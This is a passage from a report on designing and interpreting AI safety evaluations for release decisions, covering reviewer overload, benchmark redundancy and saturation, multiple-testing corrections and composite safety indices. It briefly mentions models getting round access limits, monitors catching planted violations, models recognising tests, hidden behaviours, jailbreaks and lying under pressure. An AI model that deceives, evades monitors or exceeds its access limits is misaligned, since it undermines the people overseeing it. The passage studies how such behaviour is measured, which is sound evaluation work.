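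The evidence on postponed decisions comes mostly from shopping. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Later experiments often failed to find this effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants in total and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely between experiments.

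Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants to find the source of those differences. They concluded that a large selection causes trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to choose with little effort. The two analyses can be reconciled, because an effect can be real in some conditions and still average out to nothing when other conditions make a large selection welcome.

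Neither analysis is much of a guide to a release decision. The shoppers had many options, whereas a developer has a lot of evidence about a single model and only a few options, such as releasing it, restricting it or waiting. Two of Chernev and colleagues' conditions do resemble a model review, since the task is difficult and leaders may not have settled how much risk they will accept. That makes postponement plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

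Postponement is also hard to tell from diligence. A team that asks for another round of tests may be avoiding the decision, or it may have noticed a serious gap. The reviewer can ask what result would change the decision. If no likely result would, the team is probably postponing. The same question can reveal a hasty release, when the team can name a result that would change its mind but has not run the test.

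### Expertise, teams and more time

Expertise does not reliably remove these effects. Slovic's handicappers were experts and still showed them, and Oskamp's psychologists did not clearly do better than his students. A little expertise may even hurt. In an experiment on forecasting share prices, graduate students did worse than undergraduates, probably because they relied on cues they wrongly believed were predictive.

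However, horse races and personalities are both hard to predict, and an expert cannot extract information that the evidence does not contain. A virologist reading a virology test is better placed because she can tell that a question is trivial or that an answer would fail in a laboratory. Her expertise should help her discard irrelevant results within her own field, but it is less likely to help her weigh a virology result against a cybersecurity one.

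Teams can divide the reading, which should reduce missed findings. Averaging their separate verdicts also reduces random inconsistency, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If each reviewer's errors have variance σ² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* verdicts has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*).

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three reviewers' judgements reduces the variance by a third, and no number of reviewers can reduce it by more than half. Colleagues who read the same summary and discuss the model with each other probably have highly correlated errors, so they should record their verdicts before they talk.

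More time should help with missed findings, since a reader who runs out of time cannot use the remaining pages, but it would help less with dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's students had five minutes to think about a description a few lines long, and those with more reason to think hard showed more dilution. How people use the time seems to matter more than how much they have. Another dilution experiment compared several instructions, including to try to be unbiased and to prepare to explain the judgement to others. Only the instruction to consider the opposite conclusion removed the effect.

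### From the laboratory to the model review

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how much AI evaluation evidence people read and then measured how good their verdicts were. The case for analyst overload in AI review therefore relies on analogy, which is stronger for some effects than for others.

Of the effects seen in overload experiments, missed findings are the most likely to occur in safety reporting too, because any reader with too little time will leave something out. The experiments may even understate the problem. Participants under time pressure have typically had time to read everything but struggled to use it all, whereas a reviewer with several system cards and a deadline may never open some chapters.

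Overconfidence probably affects AI reviewers too. It has appeared among experts as well as students, and reviewers rarely get the clear feedback that might correct it. A handicapper learns who won the race that afternoon, but a reviewer who wrongly clears a model may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever.

Dilution is less certain. The students could not ask where a fact came from, whereas a reviewer can rerun a test or phone the person who designed it. The student with the plants also had no real grades, so the experiment could measure how far predictions moved but not whether they became less accurate. If people give study hours too much weight to begin with, irrelevant facts could accidentally make their predictions more accurate. Similarly, a reviewer who discounts an alarming score from a noisy test because it sits among 20 dull results may be right, but only by luck, since the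 good reason to discount it is the noise.

Developers and government institutes could settle much of this with an experiment of their own. They could write 20-page and 200-page versions of a fictional system card, both containing the same serious finding, and give each version to half the reviewers with the same deadline. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second reported the finding, an experiment with about 80 reviewers in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few organisations employ 160 people who review frontier models, so several would have to run it together.

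## Choosing which measures to keep

If irrelevant results can weaken relevant ones, a developer should decide which measures its reviewers need before they start reading. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a roundtable on experiments with digital products and was written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Netflix and other companies and universities. They explain that developers have to add evaluations as people find new uses for AI products and new failures appear, but that each addition makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. In their view, each metric and evaluation should have a clear role in decisions. For example, a test of one debugging task can help developers fix a coding agent without affecting whether they launch it.

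Researchers disagreed about how to contain the growth in metrics. Some concentrated on the infrastructure for running, maintaining and inspecting large numbers of evaluations. Others wanted to measure how closely each metric is connected to the organisation's main goals, such as keeping users and earning revenue.

Safety metrics are much harder to check against outcomes than product metrics. A company can learn from past launches whether a product metric predicts that users will stay, but catastrophes are too rare to show which test scores predict them. A safety team therefore has to start with the decision it faces and ask what evidence that decision requires.

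### From the decision to the measures

The team first writes down the decision and its options, such as whether to release the model to all customers next month with its current biology filters, release it only to approved customers, or wait. The team can then work out what would have to be true for each option to be acceptable. A question like "Is the model safe?" is too vague to help anyone choose a measure.

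The decision depends on those conditions, so the team lists them as claims, which produces a short version of a safety case. It then matches each existing measure to the claim it supports. If a claim has no measure, the team needs to add a test or say openly that the decision relies on judgement. Any measures left unmatched are candidates for removal.

The team then makes each remaining measure a gate, a guardrail or a diagnostic. Before seeing any scores, it also writes down what result would change the decision. Part of the list for an invented model might look like this:

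| Claim | Measure | Role | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters stop novices getting help with known biological weapons | Expert attempts that get past the filters | Gate | More than 2 successes in 200 attempts |
| The monitors would notice if the model broke its access limits | Planted violations that the monitors catch | Gate | Fewer than 95% |
| The model respects its access limits at least as well as the last one did | Attempts to get round the limits during internal use | Guardrail | A rate clearly above the previous model's |
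| None | Scores on 12 sets of biology questions | Diagnostic | None, but staff use the scores to improve the filters |

Finally, the team merges measures that duplicate each other and retires any that can no longer affect a decision or a repair.

For Claude Opus 5, this procedure would probably have moved some tests out of the main results. Anthropic did not base its CB-1 decision on the three automated tests relevant to that threshold, so probably no score on them would have changed the protections. Staff could still use them to learn which kinds of help the filters most need to block, so they fit the diagnostic role. The biological design project affected the CB-2 verdict, and time saved on the CB-1 tests might have allowed more than three runs of it.

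### Matching measures to claims

Attaching measures to claims is the step most likely to go wrong, because a measure can look relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic sometimes offers more reassurance than its evidence supports. Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low, but the critic doubts that the behavioural tests measure alignment well, and notes that the model may have recognised some of them as tests. The critic concludes that the evidence for the rating is weaker than the card suggests, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

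A measure's name can mislead readers about what it covers. *Getting operating theatre metrics right to underpin quality improvement* (Zhang and Pandit, 2023) examines a National Health Service website that compares British hospitals. The site's "average late start time" covers only the operating lists that started late, and the site does not report how many there were. If two of one hospital's 100 lists started 30 minutes late and 60 of another's 100 started ten minutes late, the site would show 30 minutes for the first hospital and ten for the second. The average delay across all lists would be 0.6 minutes at the first and six at the second. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reported the average severity of flagged transcripts without the number flagged.

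The best-known industrial case is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP managers had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) was acceptable. But a site can reduce slips and falls while its alarms and pressure systems deteriorate. Similarly, a falling rate of mildly harmful answers in ordinary chats would be weak evidence about whether an AI agent might break into another company's computers.

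BP would not have solved its problem by cutting measures, because it did not have too many. *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (HSG254), a 2006 guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes a better approach. A site works out what could go wrong and where, then identifies the systems that control each risk. For each system, it chooses a lagging indicator, which shows whether the system achieved its purpose, and leading indicators, which show whether its critical parts are working. For a system that prevents tanks from overflowing, the lagging indicator might be the number of overflows, and a leading indicator might be the share of level alarms that staff inspected on time.

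A developer could do the same for the filters that block dangerous requests. The lagging indicator might be the number of confirmed bypasses that outsiders report, and a leading indicator might be the share of filter updates that staff tested before release. If testing is up to date but bypasses keep increasing, staff are probably testing for the wrong things. The approach is harder to apply to a model's own behaviour, because engineers know which parts of a tank system have to work, while AI developers often do not know what keeps a model well behaved.

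### What a test is worth

A test is useful for a decision only if some result would change what the decision-maker does. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, the amount by which the test reduces expected loss.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, delaying a safe one causes a loss of 5, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. Without a test, releasing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and delaying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the developer should delay.

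Now add a test with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it identifies 80% of dangerous models, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of safe ones. The developer delays after an alarming result and releases after a reassuring one. The expected loss has two parts:

- dangerous models released: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.00
- safe models delayed: 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45

The total is 2.45, so the test is worth 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05. The developer should use it if running it and reading the results cost less than that.

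A test with 55% sensitivity and 50% specificity has no value here. An alarming result raises the probability of danger from 10% to 10.9%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 9.1%. Releasing is better only when the probability is below 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%, so the developer delays either way. Reading the results takes time but leaves the expected loss at 4.5.

The value of a test also depends on which tests the developer already has. An exact copy of the good test would add nothing. A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would reduce the expected loss by about 1.2, from 2.45 to about 1.26. The first test reduces it by 2.05, so even good new evidence brings diminishing returns.

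Higher stakes can make a good test useless. If the loss from a harmful release were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should release only when the probability of danger was below about 0.5%. After a reassuring result on the good test, that probability is still 2.4%, so the developer would delay whatever the result. At the same specificity, the test would need a sensitivity of about 96% to be able to change the decision. A test that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more dangerous successor.

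The calculation needs numbers that nobody knows precisely. The sensitivity of a dangerous-capability test is especially uncertain because few models are known to be dangerous, so there is little to measure it against. Researchers can partly solve this by creating models with known faults. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, describes AuditBench, which measures how often AI investigators uncover hidden behaviours in other models. Even without such estimates, a team can try a range of plausible numbers. If a test never changes the choice anywhere in that range, it should not be a gate.

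### Finding redundant measures

To look for redundant measures, a team can rank its past models on each measure and compare each pair of rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Two measures with a correlation close to 1 are candidates for merging.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Safetywashing* to ask whether safety benchmarks duplicate capability benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This gave each model a general capability score, which they compared with its results on safety benchmarks.

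Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation with the capability score was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model and then present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

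On three other benchmarks, which test resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), more capable models tended to do slightly worse. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that these three benchmarks ranked models in much the same way, while many of the other safety benchmarks had little in common. The paper averaged the three jailbreak scores into one, which reduced the number of results without losing much information about how the models compared.

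A safety measure that correlates closely with capability can still be useful for a release decision. A hospital that plans to use a model needs to know whether that model repeats medical myths, even if more capable models usually repeat fewer. But a reviewer who already has the capability results should treat the TruthfulQA score as little additional evidence.

More recent work shows that teams cannot identify duplicate benchmarks by name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models so similarly that the two groups were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly with each other. Merging every test labelled "bias" or "refusal" could therefore discard useful information.

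BBQ, a widely used bias test, appears to measure reasoning ability more than bias. It includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They also note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A developer that removed it as redundant from such a release would have to replace it to keep reporting on bias.

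Correlations can also come from how researchers score a test. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that used a language model as a judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. The format of a test predicted these similarities better than its subject did. If two measures correlate only because they share a judge, merging them would hide the problem. It would be better to first have people or a different model rescore some of the answers.

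A redundancy check also needs enough models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. They measured the correlation between how well a model recognised harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work and how little of a harmful task it would complete itself. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When two rankings are unrelated, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. This is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. A developer that has tested only its own last few models should therefore be slow to merge measures because their results correlate.

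Among the 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B completed the least of the harmful tasks, which made it the safest on that benchmark. But it also correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of any model, so neither score could have replaced the other.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a check that takes only a few minutes, which is to calculate what a useless strategy would score. In the benchmark that uses records of agents' work, called R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If *p* is the share of unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

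2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) = 0.69.

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer should not use that score as a gate without also checking how often the model recognises harmless records.

The easiest duplicates to merge come from a single test. Solanke cites NESSiE, which measures how often a model withholds forbidden information, how often it provides permitted information, and how often it does both on a matched pair of tasks. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score on the first measure, and one that always answers gets a perfect score on the second. Neither can do well on the combined measure, so that is the one to show a decision-maker. The other two can help engineers find out why a model failed.

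Measures that rank models identically may differ in difficulty. If every model passes an easy biology test and fails a hard one, the team should keep the hard one to rule out dangerous knowledge. The team cannot tell from correlation alone which test is closer to the threshold.

### Checking for saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a numerical test for saturation. They subtract the fifth-best model's score from the best model's and divide the result by the standard error of the difference, which estimates how much of the gap could be noise. If that ratio is *R*, the saturation index is

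*S* = e^(−*R*²).

A saturation index near 1 means that a test cannot separate the leading models, and one near 0 means that it can. Of 60 general language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high. Even among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated. A developer should therefore repeat the check at every major release.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. In their formula, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, so that very large tests do not dominate their results. The standard error is then 7.5 percentage points, *R* is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which is very high. If the formula uses all 400 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points and the index is only 0.24, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for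 all 60 benchmarks, the benchmarks' order stayed similar but only 18% remained in the same category. The index is therefore better for deciding which tests to examine first than for retiring them automatically.

Desai and colleagues used a simpler rule, excluding any benchmark on which the normalised scores of the best and median models differed by less than 0.05. This removed four of their 56 benchmarks, a much smaller share than Akhtar and colleagues found, but the two groups used different benchmarks and asked different questions. Desai and colleagues also included some very small models, and a test can still separate strong models from weak ones when it no longer separates the strongest from each other. A frontier developer should therefore compare models similar to the one it is about to release.

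Whether saturation matters depends on the measure's role. If every recent model gets 98% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can no longer rule out danger and should stop being a gate. If every model refuses 99% of plainly harmful requests, the refusal test cannot rank them, but it is still a useful guardrail because a fall to 80% would be serious. If the best five models all score about 10% on a very hard test of dangerous skills, the saturation index will be high even though the low scores are informative.

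Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. For a safety gate, the plan should also include its replacement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for Claude Opus 4.6 after most of its autonomy tests became saturated. Keeping the saturated tests as gates would not have given Anthropic a better basis for its decision, but a harder test might have.

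### How hospitals accumulated measures

Hospitals have faced a similar build-up of metrics for longer. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, found that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported 162 quality metrics to outside organisations in 2018. Preparing and reporting them took an estimated 108,478 hours, or roughly 52 full-time jobs. Not counting any spending on improving care, this work cost about $5.04 million in staff time and $0.6 million in fees to outside companies.

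The cost depended heavily on how the hospital collected the data. Metrics based on insurance claims cost about $37,600 each per year, those that staff extracted from patients' charts cost about $33,900, and the four electronic metrics cost only $1,900. The study recommends reducing the number of metrics and using electronic ones where possible. An AI developer might similarly find that removing one expert study saves more staff time than removing 20 automated tests, although the expert study may be the developer's most informative evidence.

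The total number of measures can become unreasonable even when each organisation asks for a reasonable number. Healthcare Innovation's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Quantify Cost of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023) mentions a hospital and clinic network in North Carolina that was responding to 158 different measures under 14 contracts. That is about 11 per contract, which might have seemed modest to each insurer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of quality metric reporting*, 97 of the 162 metrics at Johns Hopkins applied to hospitals nationwide, so reforming the national list alone would have left the other 65 in place. AI developers could end up in the same position as more governments, customers and evaluators each add a few requirements.

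The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, tried to reduce the duplication in 2015. Its report *Vital Signs* proposed 15 core measures for the whole country, including life expectancy, childhood immunisation and infections caught in hospital. But the Institute could not make insurers and regulators drop their own lists. The National Academy of Medicine's *Observations from the Field* predicted a substantial increase in new metrics as insurers expanded contracts that tie payment to performance, and Johns Hopkins was still reporting 162 metrics in 2018. A core set reduces the work only if the organisations that ask for reports accept it in place of their own lists.

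Being selective is easier before a measure becomes a requirement. *American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes* reports that the College proposed more than 130 standards for how surgeons should perform operations but chose only six to implement. The paper argues that anyone adding to hospitals' reporting burden should first have strong evidence that the metrics improve patients' outcomes. That test would be too strict for catastrophic AI risks, because comparing outcomes would mean waiting for enough catastrophes to occur. A developer or regulator can still require anyone proposing a new measure to name a decision it could change.

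These studies show that reporting many measures is expensive, but not that hospital managers made worse decisions because they had 162 metrics instead of 15.

### Keeping a measure without showing it to everyone

The main objection to pruning is that it may remove the one measure that would have caught a new kind of failure. A test that has found nothing in ten releases can look useless and still find a problem in the eleventh. The value-of-information calculation does not solve this problem, because it includes only the dangers the team has already thought of.

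A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping the test as a diagnostic without routinely reporting its results to the people who approve the release. HSG254 advises companies to set a tolerance for each indicator, the point at which staff should report a deviation to senior managers. An AI developer could run its automated diagnostics on every new model and send any result outside the expected range to a specialist. The specialist would tell the chief executive only if they thought the result could affect the release decision.

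The tolerances must be loose enough to keep the number of false alarms manageable. If a developer runs 200 diagnostics and each has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, each release has an 87% chance of at least one. The average would be two false alarms per release, which a specialist could easily investigate. If the chance were 5% each, the average would be ten, and the specialist might start to dismiss the alarms.

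After merging several measures into one, developers should still track each measure separately in the background. If the scores on three jailbreak tests have always risen and fallen together and one becomes much worse, averaging them would partly hide the change. A simple rule could alert staff whenever the scores differ by more than they did for earlier models.

Background tests can be neglected, however. Solanke found that nobody was maintaining the code repositories for 137 of the 195 benchmarks in the catalogue. Each diagnostic therefore needs an owner who checks that it still works. Chou and colleagues also suggest testing a random sample of the product ideas that AI screening models reject. A safety team could likewise pick a few retired measures at random every quarter, run them on the newest model and read the results in full. If these often revealed something important that the main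 measures had missed, the team would have dropped too many measures.

A developer might also be tempted to call a measure diagnostic because its result is embarrassing. To prevent this, the team should record its reasons for moving or retiring a measure before it knows how the next model scored. Outside evaluators should be able to see all the diagnostic results, including those that senior leaders did not receive.

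No fixed set of measures will catch every failure that nobody thought to test for. Chou and colleagues point out that screenshots, user reports and human review can reveal problems that average scores miss. For instance, Anthropic's biological design project exposed a weakness in Opus 5 that the short biology tests had not. Dropping some measures can free up time for this kind of investigation. If each evaluation takes 15 minutes to judge, an analyst with 20 fewer results has five more hours to read transcripts and look for unexpected problems.

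## Turning many results into one verdict

Even after choosing its measures carefully, a developer may have dozens of results and only one decision to make. Some results will look bad by chance, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which ones to take seriously, as well as a way to combine the results. Either choice can change the verdict on the same evidence.

### False flags among many tests

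Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 40 safety tests, and flags any test on which the new model does worse than chance would usually explain. The significance level, α, is the probability that a test raises a flag when nothing has really changed. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in *k* tests is

1 − (1 − α)^*k*.

If a developer runs 40 independent tests, each with an α of 5%, on a model that is no worse than its predecessor, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The average number of false flags is 40 × 0.05 = 2. A developer that delayed a release after any flag would delay almost nine in ten such models.

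The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 40 tests and an α of 0.05, a test raises a flag only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that bad when nothing has changed) is below 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This lowers the chance of at least one false flag to about 5%.

The correction also reduces a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real problem. Suppose the new model's true result on one test is worse by 2.5 standard errors. Without the correction, the test flags a problem when the measured difference exceeds 1.64 standard errors, which happens about 80% of the time. With the correction, the difference must exceed 3.02 standard errors, which happens only 30% of the time.

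Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a milder correction in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are false. To keep it at or below 10% in 40 tests, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.1 ÷ 40 = 0.0025, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then flags the test with the largest p-value within its limit, along with every test with a smaller p-value.

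Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. The fourth is within its limit of 0.010, but the fifth exceeds its limit of 0.0125, so the developer flags four tests. It would have flagged five with no correction and only one with Bonferroni's. The 10% is an average over many releases, so it does not guarantee that most of these four flags are real.

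Correlation between tests changes these results. If the 40 tests were really eight groups of five identical tests, the chance of any false flag would fall from 87% to 34%. The average would still be two per release, but the flags would come in batches of five or more. A reviewer who saw five tests fail together might count one piece of evidence as five. This could easily happen with tests judged by the same language model, since Desai and colleagues found that such tests tend to rank models similarly.

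A developer can measure its own false flag rate without knowing the correlations. It can run the whole suite twice on the same model, with different random samples of questions, and compare the two runs as if they came from different models. Any flag is false because the model hasn't changed. After 20 such comparisons, the developer will have a fair idea of how many flags to expect from an unchanged model and how often they occur together.

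### Missed dangers

Researchers developed these corrections largely to keep false findings out of the scientific literature, where someone may still find a missed effect in a later study. In safety work, a missed danger can reach customers, while a false flag may take only a few hours to retest. A developer should therefore accept more false flags at first and remove them with a second test.

The table compares four rules for the same 40 tests. Under the last two, the developer repeats any flagged test with four times as many questions, all new, and a significance level of 1%. Quadrupling the questions halves the standard error, so a real decline of 2.5 standard errors in the first test is 5 standard errors in the retest.

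| Rule | Chance of detecting the real decline | Average false flags if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at 5% | 80% | 2 |
| Flag with the Bonferroni correction | 30% | 0.05 |
| Flag at 5%, then retest | 80% | 0.02 |
| Flag at 20%, then retest | 95% | 0.08 |

The last rule is much better than Bonferroni's at finding the problem and produces almost as few false flags. However, an average of eight tests would need retesting at four times their original size, which adds 80% to the total amount of testing. The developer must also have new questions ready, because repeating the old ones could reproduce the same error. Retesting suits automated tests much better than expert red-teaming.

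For the most serious dangers, a developer can treat a model as unsafe unless every test shows that it is safe. Suppose a model must pass ten tests, each with at most a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds that test's risk limit. A model that exceeds even one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. But a safe model with a 95% chance of passing each test has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent.

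Reversing the burden of proof also prevents a developer from passing a gate with too little data. A model that produces no dangerous answers in 20 attempts could still produce them 14% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 attempts without a dangerous answer.

### Rules for combining results

Suppose two models have risk scores from 0 to 100 in five areas, with higher scores meaning more risk. Model A scores 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80. Model B scores 30 in every area.

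| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24 | 30 | A |
| Geometric mean | 15.2 | 30 | A |
| Root mean square | 36.9 | 30 | B |
| Worst score | 80 | 30 | B |
| Number of scores above a limit of 50 | 1 | 0 | B |

The mean allows four good scores to make up for one bad one. In a weighted mean, how much they make up for it depends on the weights. With equal weights, each of the five areas counts for 20%. If the fifth area counted for more than 29%, and the other four shared the rest equally, Model B would be rated safer.

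The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. People often recommend it to stop good scores from hiding bad ones. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.1.

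However, high scores are good in that example. Very low numbers pull the geometric mean down sharply, and on a risk scale these are the safest results, so the geometric mean makes Model A look even better than the ordinary mean does. If the developer first subtracts each risk score from 100 to get a safety score, Model A's geometric mean is 66.6 and Model B's is 70, so Model B ranks as safer. Anyone who uses a geometric mean should check which way the scale runs.

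The root mean square is the square root of the average of the squared scores. It gives high risk scores more weight than the mean does but still counts the others, so it is a compromise between the mean and the worst score.

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If a score of 10 meant a 1% chance of a catastrophe, 30 meant 3% and 80 meant 8%, and the five dangers were independent, Model A would have an 11.6% chance of causing at least one catastrophe and Model B a 14.1% chance, so the mean would rank them correctly. But if the danger doubled with every ten points, Model A's total danger would be more than six times Model B's. Test scores rarely come with a conversion to danger, so a developer that averages them assumes that each extra point adds the same amount.

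Taking the worst score avoids that assumption but is sensitive to noise. Suppose a model's true risk is 30 in every area and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The highest of five scores averages about 36, and the highest of 40 averages about 41. A developer that tests more thoroughly therefore reports a worse result for the same model. Anthropic's practice of taking the highest score from several Claude Opus 5 snapshots has a similar effect. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes a score of 0.802 against a mark of 0.80 even harder to interpret.

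Under an "any gate fails" rule, the developer sets a limit, or gate, for each area and holds the release if the model exceeds any of them. The limit can be stricter for a biology test than for a test of rudeness. However, the rule treats barely exceeding a limit the same as a disastrous failure, and every extra gate adds another chance of a false failure. The rule works best with a few gates, each backed by enough data.

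Frontier developers' policies mostly avoid a single score. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5 was "CB-1 but not CB-2", and good results in cybersecurity could not have changed it. With a separate verdict for each area, staff also know which safeguards to apply. They could not work out from an overall risk score of 24 whether to improve the biology filters or the monitoring of agents.

Experts can also read the evidence and assign a grade without a formula. They can notice that a test was badly designed or that two results conflict, but different experts may weigh the same evidence differently.

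### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

Outside organisations that compare many models or companies have more reason to produce a single number. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the Risk Index on the AI Dashboard, a simple average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The table gives three models' scores as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded them on 15 May.

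| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to attacks while working as an agent | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 |
| Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 |
| Misjudging its own accuracy on hard academic questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
| Deception in text-based games (Machiavelli) | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
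| Harmful actions in text adventures (TextQuests) | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points, and the virology test accounts for 7.0 of them. Without that test, the averages would be 33.3 and 33.9, practically a tie. GPT-5.5 did better on three of the six tests, including resistance to attacks and honesty under pressure. Someone choosing a model to handle customers' emails might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 despite its worse overall score.

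The six tests are weighted equally, but a test affects the ranking only if models score differently on it. Across the eight models with results, virology scores ranged over 58 points and Machiavelli scores over 14, so the virology test has much more influence on the ranking. Using a geometric mean would also move Grok 4.3 just ahead of GPT-5.5, at 34.5 to 35.0 (lower is better). Grok's very low TextQuests score would outweigh its 90.1 on attacks.

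Missing results also affect the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max had no score for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests. It would have averaged 53.9 and ranked fourth of eight if it had matched GPT-5.5 on the missing test, but 62.1 and seventh if it had matched DeepSeek's 90.9.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition of its assessment, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from testing practices to whistleblower protection. Seven experts assigned letter grades for the domains in their own fields. The institute converted the grades to numbers, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

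The domains contain between four and ten indicators each but count equally toward the total. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. If a reviewer weighted them equally, each indicator of existential safety would count for 4.2% of the total and each indicator of information sharing for 1.7%. A company's score on the AI Dashboard, one of nine indicators of current harms, would count for 1.9%, and the MASK test within it for 0.3%.

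A single indicator can cover many tests. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compiled an evidence sheet on dangerous-capability tests. The entry for Claude Opus 4 alone lists 22 tests or groups of tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, plus an alignment assessment covering 14 topics. A grade makes this much evidence manageable, but a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell which tests influenced it.

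Anthropic came first in the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, a C. OpenAI had scored 2.31, a C+, in the 2025 edition. The 0.03-point drop lowered its grade because the Institute rounds down to the next grade boundary. Rounding to the nearest grade would have left OpenAI at C+ and given Anthropic a B−.

A change of 0.03 is too small to mean much. The Institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since the previous edition. If five reviewers had graded each domain, with independent errors of about half a grade point, chance alone would typically move a company's overall score by 0.09. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

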